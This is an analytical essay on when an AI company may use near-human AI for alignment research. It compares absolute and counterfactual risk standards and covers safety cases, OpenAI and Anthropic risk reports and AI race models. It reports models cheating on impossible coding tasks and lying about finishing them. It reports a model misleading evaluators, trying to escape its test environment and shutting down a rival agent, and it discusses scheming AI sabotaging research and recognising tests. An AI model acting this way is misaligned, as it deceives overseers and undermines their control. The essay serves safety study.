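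They expect alignment research to contain many of these tasks because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. A company that wants a more capable model can train it, score it on a benchmark and try again, but it cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. So researchers have to study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real system.

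This complicates Carlsmith's proposal to automate empirical research first, because empirical work also involves judgment calls, even when it looks clear-cut. An agent that searches for bad behavior in a model has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. A human reviewer may check the code and the statistics without noticing that the agent looked for the wrong thing.

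People make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. Physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on such a correction, because a company might deploy a misaligned AI based on an overconfident assessment before anyone finds the error.

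They give several reasons why people may find an AI's errors harder to catch than a human researcher's:

- Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
- Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes as each other.
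- Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, which puts pressure on reviewers to hurry.
- The solutions for very capable AI may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

Some evidence suggests that models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. However, they acknowledge that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. They predict that AI errors will become harder to catch than human ones, but do not measure this.

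The human graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected both of the AI's papers, but they had already spent months on the same questions and knew what a good answer looked like. A company that uses AI to do new alignment research will rarely have reviewers who have already done the same work themselves.

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and the theory is wrong, the probability of scheming may be much higher. The three checks had the same problem, but here an AI may have written hundreds of papers with connections that no person has traced. The connections can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to manipulate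 its own training, every paper that relied on it being unable to do so becomes unreliable at once.

Together, these problems can lead to catastrophe even if the AI doing the research isn't scheming. Suppose an honest agent designs a new measure of honesty, and nobody realizes that it mostly rewards a model for sounding candid. Other agents spend months improving the next model's score. Human reviewers find the experiments well run, and the final risk estimate is very low. The company then deploys the next model, which is scheming even though it sounds candid.

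A company using an absolute bar should include this possibility in *a*, since its own use of AI for research would have caused the catastrophe. The possibility is easy to leave out, because a safety case can show that the current AI is honest and well contained without establishing whether people will draw false conclusions from its research.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents to do better on hard-to-supervise tasks. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but they would need a way to tell whether it had. They could also use scalable oversight to divide a hard judgment into easier ones. Some of the smaller judgments would still be difficult, and existing methods don't recombine them well when their errors are connected.

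The paper proposes experiments that could show how serious the problem is. In one, a team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would use AI to help find them. In another, people without expert knowledge would use AI to work on research problems whose answers experts already know but the AI has not seen. Good results would make it easier to trust a safety assessment that AI had helped to write. Until then, the argument seems strong enough to justify keeping the most important judgments with people. Human judgment may also be flawed, but that does not make an absolute standard easier to meet.

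### What safety engineers find missing

AI developers borrowed the safety case from older industries. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, and it later spread to fields such as aviation, cars and healthcare. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use this history to justify safety cases while leaving out much of what makes them useful. If the methods used for AI differ too much from those of the older industries, the record of those industries is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

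Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas in safety engineering a safety case starts with a system's design and continues until the system is taken out of use. AI safety cases also tend to argue that a model is safe because developers have looked for problems and not found them. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout their development, with a successful test flight being only part of the argument.

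This criticism applies especially to alignment research, because a safety case written for release would come after the company had already started using the model. An argument based on design would also help with the weakness of testing, because a company that can explain why its training methods should not produce a scheming model depends less on catching one afterward. Such an argument is hard to make because AI developers understand much less about how training shapes a model's goals than aircraft engineers understand about wings.

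Feakins and colleagues also warn about what safety engineers call "paper safety", where a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Greenblatt has similarly objected that AI safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. That answers Greenblatt only if companies collect evidence this way, and a company in a hurry to use a new model has an obvious reason not to.

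They also disagree with a suggestion in earlier AI work that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak systems. They think the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it matters that the organization around it is careful. A near-human AI researcher seems a good example, since the safety case may depend on whether tired staff really read what the AI produces.

Feakins and colleagues propose using a standard diagram that links an overall safety goal to smaller goals and then to evidence. They apply it to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the intended goals, and list controls for development, deployment and afterward. The diagram would make gaps in an argument easier to see, but it does not show how to get reliable evidence that a model is not deceptive. Feakins and colleagues also accept that many quantitative methods from engineering may not transfer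 to AI. The field lacks the established standards that engineers in other industries use to derive safety requirements.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have produced

OpenAI moved toward the engineers' view of timing in September 2026, shortly after it paused training of its most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). But OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

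The guidelines include some protection against safety cases that are sound only on paper. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The people running the training must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company must have a plan for immediately pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the argument.

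The veto places the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which suits an absolute standard. The dissenting report could also help uncover shared assumptions, though a colleague who has learned the same methods may share them. An outside reviewer might be more likely to notice them.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines also recommend that developers track how often models recognize tests and set levels at which they will block a model. The article adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A company could therefore follow them fully and still have no safety case for using the trained model as an alignment researcher.

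OpenAI filled in part of this gap two months later with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves from there to outside users. The company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research stage, so it depends heavily on restricting what a model can reach. It expects alignment to matter more as models gain broader access. If a company wants to give its AI real research work, its safety case therefore has to rely more on alignment as the restrictions loosen.

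Anthropic has gone further in publishing arguments about the risk from particular models. Its pilot report of summer 2025 argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's review (2025). By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The new rating covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used inside the company.

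ITmedia attributes the higher risk rating to Mythos 5's behavior in controlled tests designed to provoke misconduct. The model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. In an experiment where several agents competed for resources, it shut down a rival agent. Anthropic's decision to raise the rating counts in favor of its process, since a company whose safety work existed only on paper would have little reason to do so. However, a rating of "low" shows whether a model meets an absolute standard only if the company has also said how low the risk must be.

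Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the August argument as eight numbered claims. Among other things, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. It supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, an examination of how it trained the current models, and direct assessment of their alignment.

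These four lines of evidence are probably not independent. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, both its direct assessment and its experience with earlier models become less reliable, since that experience came partly from evaluations. Anthropic also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would weaken any inference from earlier models. Listing these limitations is useful, but the committee still has to work out how many of the claims would fail together.

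The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Having an AI look for faults in the argument may well help, and people remain responsible for the assessment. But the review is an early example of the arrangement that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which AI helps judge whether AI is safe.

Outside reviewers such as METR provide another check. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and its reviews can affect the published argument. After reviewing the February 2026 report's section on automated research and development, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public version that METR's revised review anticipated.

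METR's access has varied, however. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their METR review of the August report "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator thezvi describes METR as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. That combination is plausible, but it makes it hard to say whether the company has met an absolute bar, which it is supposed to meet with an argument and not just a correct conclusion.

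METR had much more information for the section on automated research and development, including a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

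## Comparing the risk of using the AI with the risk of not using it

A company that cannot show that its AI is safe by an absolute standard may still argue that not using it would be more dangerous. It then has to estimate the risk of using the AI, the risk of not using it, and how much of the second risk the AI's research would remove. Karnofsky set out much of this reasoning in 2022, in a scenario about an imaginary company called Magma.

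### Magma's choice

Karnofsky assumes that very powerful AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. In his scenario, an AI company called Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world dramatically. No one else is likely to deploy a comparable system for somewhere between six months and two years, and Magma can use that time to make its own system safer.

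Magma faces an action risk if it deploys the AI, because the AI may have unintended goals and take control. It also faces an inaction risk if it holds back, because another developer may go ahead with less care. Karnofsky concludes that Magma should try to reduce the chance that others cause a catastrophe while avoiding causing one itself.

He divides the scenario into three phases. In the first, nobody has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works mainly on alignment, but it also protects its systems from theft, looks for deals with other companies to reduce the pressure to race, and shares evidence and methods that could make everyone's AI safer. The second phase begins when Magma has a powerful system it can trust but less careful developers could still deploy a dangerous one. Magma can use its AI to patch security flaws, look for misaligned systems and do more alignment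 research. By the third phase, the risk from misaligned AI is very low everywhere, and the main danger is what people do with AI that obeys them.

In this plan, Magma mostly waits until it is confident in its AI before relying on it. With that much confidence, it could probably meet an absolute bar as well. The counterfactual bar matters more toward the end of the first phase, when Magma needs help with alignment and the only AI that can provide it is one Magma does not yet trust.

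Karnofsky would take a chance on such an AI only in an emergency. Suppose Magma becomes convinced that somebody has to stop dangerous AI projects around the world, and that milder measures have failed. Governments might then need new technology to enforce a ban, and advanced AI might be able to develop it. Karnofsky would want that AI to be very likely safe, but as "a true last resort" he can imagine a case for running a real risk of catastrophe from Magma's own AI if the alternative is to stand by while others deploy theirs. In a footnote, he says the bar should be high, because any developer will tend to believe that the world is better off if it acts first.

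That passage is about deploying AI to stop other projects, which is very different from having it run alignment experiments. In a shorter essay the same year, Karnofsky wrote more generally that, in theory, a developer should deploy an AI if the risks of not deploying it are greater. He added that this comparison depends on information that is hard to get, and that developers will easily persuade themselves that their own systems are safer than others'.

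The comparison can also favor letting another firm go first. Researchers who extended the scenario imagine that Magma starts with a 10% chance of building a fully aligned AI, while another firm has a 4% chance. Magma then tests its system. Since the system is probably misaligned, the tests will usually find evidence of misalignment, and Magma's estimate may well fall below 4%. Magma should then prefer to let the other firm try, even though Magma was the more careful developer. A company that compares the risks before testing its AI therefore needs to compare them again afterward.

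Magma has less time in later versions of the scenario. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* places the company within a few months of the frontier in early 2025. It assumes that AI could readily automate AI research and development within three years at most, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year. Such a company would find it harder to rely on its human staff alone for alignment research, but would also have less time to find out whether its AI is safe to use.

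### What could go wrong without the research

The risk of inaction that Karnofsky describes comes from other developers, but *r* also includes the risk from the company's own later AI. Even without rivals, a company that keeps its near-human AI out of alignment research may still build a far more capable AI and rely on human researchers, who Carlsmith warns may be too slow to make it safe.

The company needs different evidence for each part of *r*. To estimate the risk from rivals, it has to know how close and how careful they are, and what they would do if it held back. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky predicted that if Anthropic withdrew, its competitors would carry on much as before, welcoming the better chance of winning and finding it easier to recruit. He expected only a slight slowdown even if everyone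 who shares his view of the danger left AI development.

To estimate the risk from its own later AI, the company mostly needs to know its own plans. It can lower this risk by waiting, which gives people more time to do alignment research. Waiting has a downside even if the company has no rivals.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, estimates the risk of delaying superintelligence in an idealized world where everyone can slow down together. He assumes a 10% chance per century of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, or about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would end these dangers, each year without it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than that. Carlsmith thinks this would be easy for at least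 the first few years, though maybe not for decades.

The same reasoning gives a rough limit for a company with no rivals. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to make the next system as safe as they could make it in one year with AI's help. The extra nine years would add about 0.9% of risk from other causes, so the counterfactual bar would permit an action risk of up to about 0.9%. If the researchers needed only three years without AI, the limit would be about 0.2%. Both limits are close to what someone might choose for an absolute bar. The limit would be much larger only if the company had a rival or would not wait.

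The result also depends on counting only catastrophes. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that if only people alive today matter, even an ideally coordinated world should delay superintelligence for a few years at most. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations and is willing to wait longer, but he criticizes some absolute standards for the delay they could cause. If people keep a pause in place until they have a formal proof of safety, or something close to a consensus, they may go on running other risks long after the pause has stopped doing much good.

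### How much risk the comparison allows

Let *b* be the share of *r* that the AI's research removes. The risk that remains if the use itself does no harm, *s* in the earlier notation, is then *r*(1 − *b*), and the counterfactual bar becomes

*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*(1 − *b*) < *r*

Subtracting the remaining risk, *r*(1 − *b*), from both sides gives

*a*(1 − *r*(1 − *b*)) < *rb*

The right side is the probability that the research prevents a catastrophe. The left side is the probability that the use causes one when nothing else would have. The bar permits the use if it prevents more than it adds. Dividing gives the limit on the action risk:

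*a* < *rb* / (1 − *r*(1 − *b*))

For example, if *r* is 20% and the research removes a tenth of it, the other risk falls from 20% to 18%. The limit is 2% divided by 82%, or about 2.4%. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Risk without the use (*r*) | Limit on *a* if research removes 1% of *r* | If it removes 10% | If it removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 2.4% | 11% |
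| 50% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 80% | 3.8% | 29% | 67% |

The counterfactual standard allows more risk when the baseline risk is higher. If the baseline risk of catastrophe is 80%, research that reduces it by only a tenth could justify a 29% chance that the company itself causes the catastrophe. If catastrophe were otherwise certain, the standard would permit any use of the AI that left some chance of survival.

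The formula also shows when it is reasonable to compare *a* and *r* directly. In Karnofsky's footnote, a developer in an emergency might reason that its own AI could well cause a catastrophe but other people's AI is even more likely to. That reasoning works if using the AI would remove the other risk completely, because *b* is then 100% and the limit on *a* is *r*. Research will rarely remove all of it. A lab therefore can't justify going ahead just because its AI carries a 10% risk and the alternative carries 20%. With those numbers, the research would have to remove more than 44% of the other risk before using the AI made anyone safer.

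A dangerous rival can also matter less than the table suggests, because the table assumes that the research reduces all of *r* by the same share. A company's research may help only with its own systems. Suppose rivals pose a 15% risk and the company's later AI poses a 6% risk. If the two are independent, the combined risk is about 20%. If the research halves only the company's 6%, the bar permits an action risk of about 3.1%.

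That limit would be the same if the rivals posed no risk or a 50% risk. Their risk reduces the chance of survival by the same proportion whether or not the company uses its AI, so it cancels out of the comparison. A company therefore cannot justify a greater risk by pointing to reckless competitors unless its research would make those competitors safer or otherwise protect people from them.

If the rivals adopted the company's methods and halved their own risk too, the limit would rise from 3.1% to about 11%. The risk the company may take therefore depends heavily on whether it shares what it learns. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a frontier company can reduce risk by developing safety measures cheap enough for competitors to adopt. But in the Magma scenario, he notes that information about making AI safe will often overlap with information about making it powerful. Magma might therefore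 share some results only with developers it considers careful, although these are probably not the rivals that worry it most.

All of these figures assume that whether the use goes wrong is independent of whether something else would have gone wrong anyway. But the failures may have a common cause. For instance, if alignment is much harder than anyone expected, the company's AI and its rivals' AI might both be misaligned. In the extreme case, the company's AI would cause a catastrophe only when somebody else's would have caused one later. With *r* at 20% and *b* at 10%, the limit on *a* would then be 20%, compared with 2.4% if the failures were independent.

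Carlsmith points out that different developers' alignment efforts may not fail together, in which case one company's risk adds to everyone else's. The failures probably overlap in part. A company should be reluctant to assume a large overlap, partly because that assumption is convenient for it. And if alignment is so hard that every developer would fail, the AI's research is less likely to help, which lowers *b*.

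### When the research makes things worse

If the research increases the other risk, *b* is negative, and so is the limit on *a*. With *r* at 20% and *b* at −10%, the other risk rises to 22%, and the formula gives a limit of about −2.6%. Since *a* is a probability and cannot be negative, using the AI fails the bar even if the AI is perfectly contained and has no wish to harm anyone.

This could happen if the research leads people to trust a dangerous system, as Bowkis and colleagues fear. The research director should count this possibility either in *a*, as a catastrophe that using the AI causes, or in *b*, as research that does harm, but not in both.

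A scheming AI could have a similar effect. If it withholds its best ideas, *b* may fall to around zero, and the company will be taking the action risk for almost no benefit. If it sabotages the work, *b* can become negative. Scheming therefore makes the AI more dangerous and its research less valuable. A company that assumes the AI might be scheming when it estimates *a*, but not when it estimates *b*, will be too permissive.

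Honest and accurate research could also increase the risk if it speeds up AI capabilities more than alignment. Karnofsky thinks that even a few months with human-level AI could produce "millions of person-years" of labor, which could greatly improve alignment research. But *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a preprint, argues that automation will probably accelerate capabilities research much more than alignment research. It might accelerate capabilities such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

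A company should count only the acceleration of capabilities research that this particular use would cause. If it and its rivals already use AI for capabilities research and would continue anyway, putting some of the same AI on alignment may do little to speed up capabilities. Acceleration is a much stronger objection when a company builds or improves an AI to do alignment research and then finds that the AI is also very good at capabilities research.

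Since *b* is uncertain, the company needs an average that includes the bad cases. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the research will cut the other risk by 30%, and a 30% chance that it will mislead people and raise that risk by 60%. The average benefit is

70% × 30% − 30% × 60% = 3%

With *r* at 20%, the limit on *a* is about 0.7%. If the company had ignored the chance of being misled, it would have used a benefit of 30% and calculated a limit of about 7%. A committee could therefore approve a risk ten times the correct limit even if it judged the AI's danger correctly.

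### Whether it is right to impose one risk to reduce another

So far, the comparison has treated a catastrophe as equally bad whoever causes it. Suppose using the AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and the research would cut the risk of catastrophe from other causes from 20% to 16%. The total risk then falls from 20% to about 17.7%. A defender of the counterfactual standard can argue that refusing to use the AI would leave everyone in more danger, including people who have never heard of the company.

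Using the AI differs from the usual case of imposing a risk on others. When a factory pollutes a river, the owners profit and the people downstream get sick. But an AI catastrophe would affect more or less everyone, so if the estimates are right, using the AI lowers the overall risk to the same people it endangers. Anyone who cared only about avoiding a catastrophe would choose to use it. An absolute limit of 1% would forbid that and leave those people facing a 20% risk.

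The objection is that the people exposed to the risk have not consented to it. In the example, there is about a 1.7% chance that the company causes a catastrophe when people would otherwise have been safe. Many of them would probably refuse this risk if they could. A surgeon normally needs a patient's consent to operate, even if the operation carries a 5% risk of death and the patient faces a 20% risk without it.

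Some people also think it matters who does the harm. Carlsmith mentions that a developer might leave the race because it decides that it would be unacceptable to be the one to destroy humanity, even if someone else is about to do it anyway. On this view, a developer has a special duty not to cause the catastrophe, and showing that the total risk is lower does not remove that duty.

A defender can reply that nobody consented to the 20% either. Nobody can ask eight billion people, and holding back is also a choice that affects all of them. Doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies without waiting for permission. This is a good reply, but we trust the doctor partly because other people trained her, her hospital has rules, and she does not stand to make a fortune from the operation. An AI company, by contrast, estimates the danger, the benefit and its own competence itself, and it gains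 commercially from having the more powerful AI.

Karnofsky has answered a related charge, that working at a company that tries to keep up in the AI race is inherently unethical. He accepts the moral reasoning behind this charge in cases such as littering, where the world would be better if everyone who thinks as you do behaved differently. But he does not think AI is like this, because many of the people racing do not want to slow down. Some do not believe in the risks and others may not care about them, so he could infer very little about what they would do from his own decision to leave the race.

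If Karnofsky is right about the other developers, this is a fair answer to people who think a careful company could end the race by setting an example. It is a weaker answer to people outside the company, because the company doesn't gain the authority to risk their lives just because its refusal would achieve little. Karnofsky is also not a neutral judge, since he works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, its co-founder and president.

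Another objection is that the company may have helped create the danger it now cites. Suppose its earlier products intensified the race and raised *r* from 10% to 20%. If its research removes a tenth of the risk in either case, the limit on *a* rises from about 1.1% to 2.4%. The company may then take more than twice as much risk because it made the world more dangerous. A defender can reply that a driver who causes a crash should still pull people out of the wreck. That seems right once the crash has happened, but it doesn't justify telling companies in advance that increasing the danger will loosen their limit.

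The comparison can also cover a whole company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith compares the world with and without Anthropic, counting its contribution to the AI race as a harm. He feels worse about an AI landscape without Anthropic than about the present one, though he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm. He also thinks that a person can do good work inside a company that is harmful overall. The same could be true of a particular use of AI, which may lower the total risk even if the company should never have existed. Showing that a use meets the counterfactual standard therefore does little to justify the decisions that led up to it.

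The risks from repeated decisions to use AI can also add up. Karnofsky expects Magma to face a series of alignment problems as its systems become more capable. If the company uses five generations of AI for research, and each carries an independent 2% action risk, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is nearly 10%. Each decision may have been better than refusing at the time, but the company would have exposed everyone to this combined risk without anyone deciding that it was acceptable.

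These objections seem stronger against a company making the comparison alone than against making it at all. Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic, thinks that if unregulated AI could kill everyone, it should be illegal for a company to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards. He would expect safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A regulator cannot obtain everyone's consent, but it can answer to the public, which a company's safety committee does not. Carlsmith would let the standards change if unapproved projects were catching up, so his regulator would still have to compare the risks. No such regulator exists between countries, and a government worried about a foreign rival may be as tempted as a company to think that its own AI is safer.

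## How the comparison can mislead, and what defenders reply

The calculations so far have taken the company's options and estimates, and its rivals' behavior, as given. A company can get the arithmetic right and still make the world more dangerous if it compares the wrong courses of action or misjudges how others will react.

### Leaving out an option

Suppose that never using the AI for alignment research leaves a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that using it now would cut this to 18% if the use itself did no harm. The counterfactual bar then permits an action risk of up to about 2.4%. But the company could instead spend six months testing the AI and improving its safeguards before using it. If that brings the total risk down to 12%, using the AI now is the wrong choice even if the action risk is zero, because the total risk would be lower than if the company never used the AI but still six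 points higher than if it waited.

The company therefore has to compare each plan with the best alternative it can find. The alternatives include partial ones, such as using the AI only on benchmarked problems in small models while the tests continue.

An example about countries has the same gap. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that the United States is about to build artificial superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The US regards these two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. Katzke and Futerman reply that the two countries could agree not to build it, and that both would prefer this.

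A defender of the comparison can reply that the better option often doesn't exist. The 12% risk from waiting six months might not include what rivals could do in that time. If it doesn't, waiting is still better than a harmless use now, which has an 18% risk, as long as the added risk of catastrophe during the wait is below about 6.8% (6.8% + 93.2% × 12% ≈ 18%). Above that, the company should use the AI now.

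The wait may also be much longer than six months. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he saw no plausible way for Anthropic to secure its models against state-backed attackers within about two years without a pause that might last for years, or something with a similar effect. And a better-checked AI will nearly always be available later, so a company that always waits will never use one. These are good reasons to estimate the downsides of waiting, but they don't justify leaving it out of the comparison.

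### When rivals respond

The comparison treats rivals' behavior as fixed, but rivals may speed up because the company has. The company may therefore be contributing to the competitors' recklessness that it cites.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI succeeds and a 30% chance of disaster.

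A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *L*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *L* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *L* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *L*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake when

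*L*(1 − *e*) ≥ *L* − Δ, which means *L* ≤ Δ/*e*

If the leader's safety level exceeds Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between teams, the second team is tempted to cut its own precautions and win. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%. No team in the model wants a disaster, but each cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until none can gain by cutting further.

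More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If capability and safety vary over the same range, enmity is at its maximum and no team knows even its own capability, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team knows every other team's capability, the figures rise to 67% and 83%. This is a problem for a counterfactual standard, because applying it requires companies to find out how far along their rivals are. But adding teams makes the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

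The model assumes a single winner and equal enmity between all teams, so its percentages are not forecasts. But it shows why a company should not treat its rivals' behavior as fixed. Suppose a company's AI-assisted research would cut total risk from 20% to 16% if rivals carried on as before. If rivals respond to the company's faster progress by testing less, and this adds six points, total risk is 22%. Using the AI then fails the counterfactual standard, even if the AI itself is harmless.

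Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between countries can defeat its own purpose. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but point out that a government whose rival is close to such an advantage has a reason to attack the rival's project before it finishes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites their work, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

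Winning the race would also be dangerous. An AI that could overwhelm the world's armies would threaten its own country if people lost control of it. Such an advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. If the US did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have enormous power over other Americans, and that could end the democracy they were racing to protect.

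Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If rivals can steal the research, as happened with the Manhattan Project, the US project helps them keep up, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", where each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too. The payoffs are invented, and a larger reward for racing alone would raise the threshold.

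Only part of this applies to a company using near-human AI for alignment research. Companies do not bomb each other's data centers, and better alignment methods need not alarm anyone. But if the research also makes the company's AI more capable, competitors may rush to match it, or obtain the results and catch up.

Karnofsky replies that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right that competitors would carry on much as before without Anthropic, then the comparison has little effect on competitors to count. This seems more plausible for a mid-ranked company than for the leader, because competitors have more reason to match the leader's progress.

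### Small risks that add up

Action risks add up across companies just as they do across generations of one company's AI. If five developers each accept an independent 2% risk, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

Each company may still have passed its own comparison. In the earlier example, a company with a 2% action risk passed because its research cut the other risk from 20% to 16%. But suppose all five do much the same research. The other risk still falls only to 16%, while the world runs five action risks. The total is then

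1 − (0.98⁵ × 0.84) ≈ 24%

which is worse than if none of them had used AI for the research.

A defender can reply that at least four of the companies applied the counterfactual standard incorrectly. Once one company has done the research and shared it, the others gain nothing by repeating it, so the standard forbids them to take the risk. This is right, but companies can apply the standard this way only if they know about each other's work, and much of that work is secret.

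Risk can also build up if the baseline moves. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what already exists, so developers assessing it have to choose what to compare the system with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction between a fixed historical standard and marginal risk in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

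Suppose developers accept any model that adds no more than one percentage point to the risk from existing models. Ten such models could raise the risk from 2% to 12%, although nobody approved an increase of more than one point. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which one developer weakens its safeguards and many others use this to justify weakening theirs at the same time.

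A counterfactual bar, if applied strictly, does not allow small increases in risk to accumulate, because it requires the total risk to fall. They can accumulate when a company treats each small increase as no increase. Measuring every model against the risk at the same past date would make the accumulation visible.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, argues that one developer's share of the risk is not small. There are only three to ten frontier developers, so the risk from one should be a tenth to a third of the total. If the total chance of catastrophe is 30%, even a tenth of that is 3%.

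A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gave a counterexample. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of aligning it well enough. Whoever builds one first decides the outcome for everybody. The total risk is about 89%, and it falls only to about 86% if one developer drops out. Each developer can truthfully say that leaving would make little difference, but the risk from them would be zero if all three left.

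Another commenter objected that nobody justifies working on advanced AI by saying that they add little risk, and that people do it because they think they improve the odds of a good future. The post's author replied that he was criticizing how "marginal risk" had become an accepted concept, whatever particular people's reasons were. The difference matters because a company that claims to improve the odds has to show a benefit, while one that relies on marginal risk has to show only that the added harm is small.

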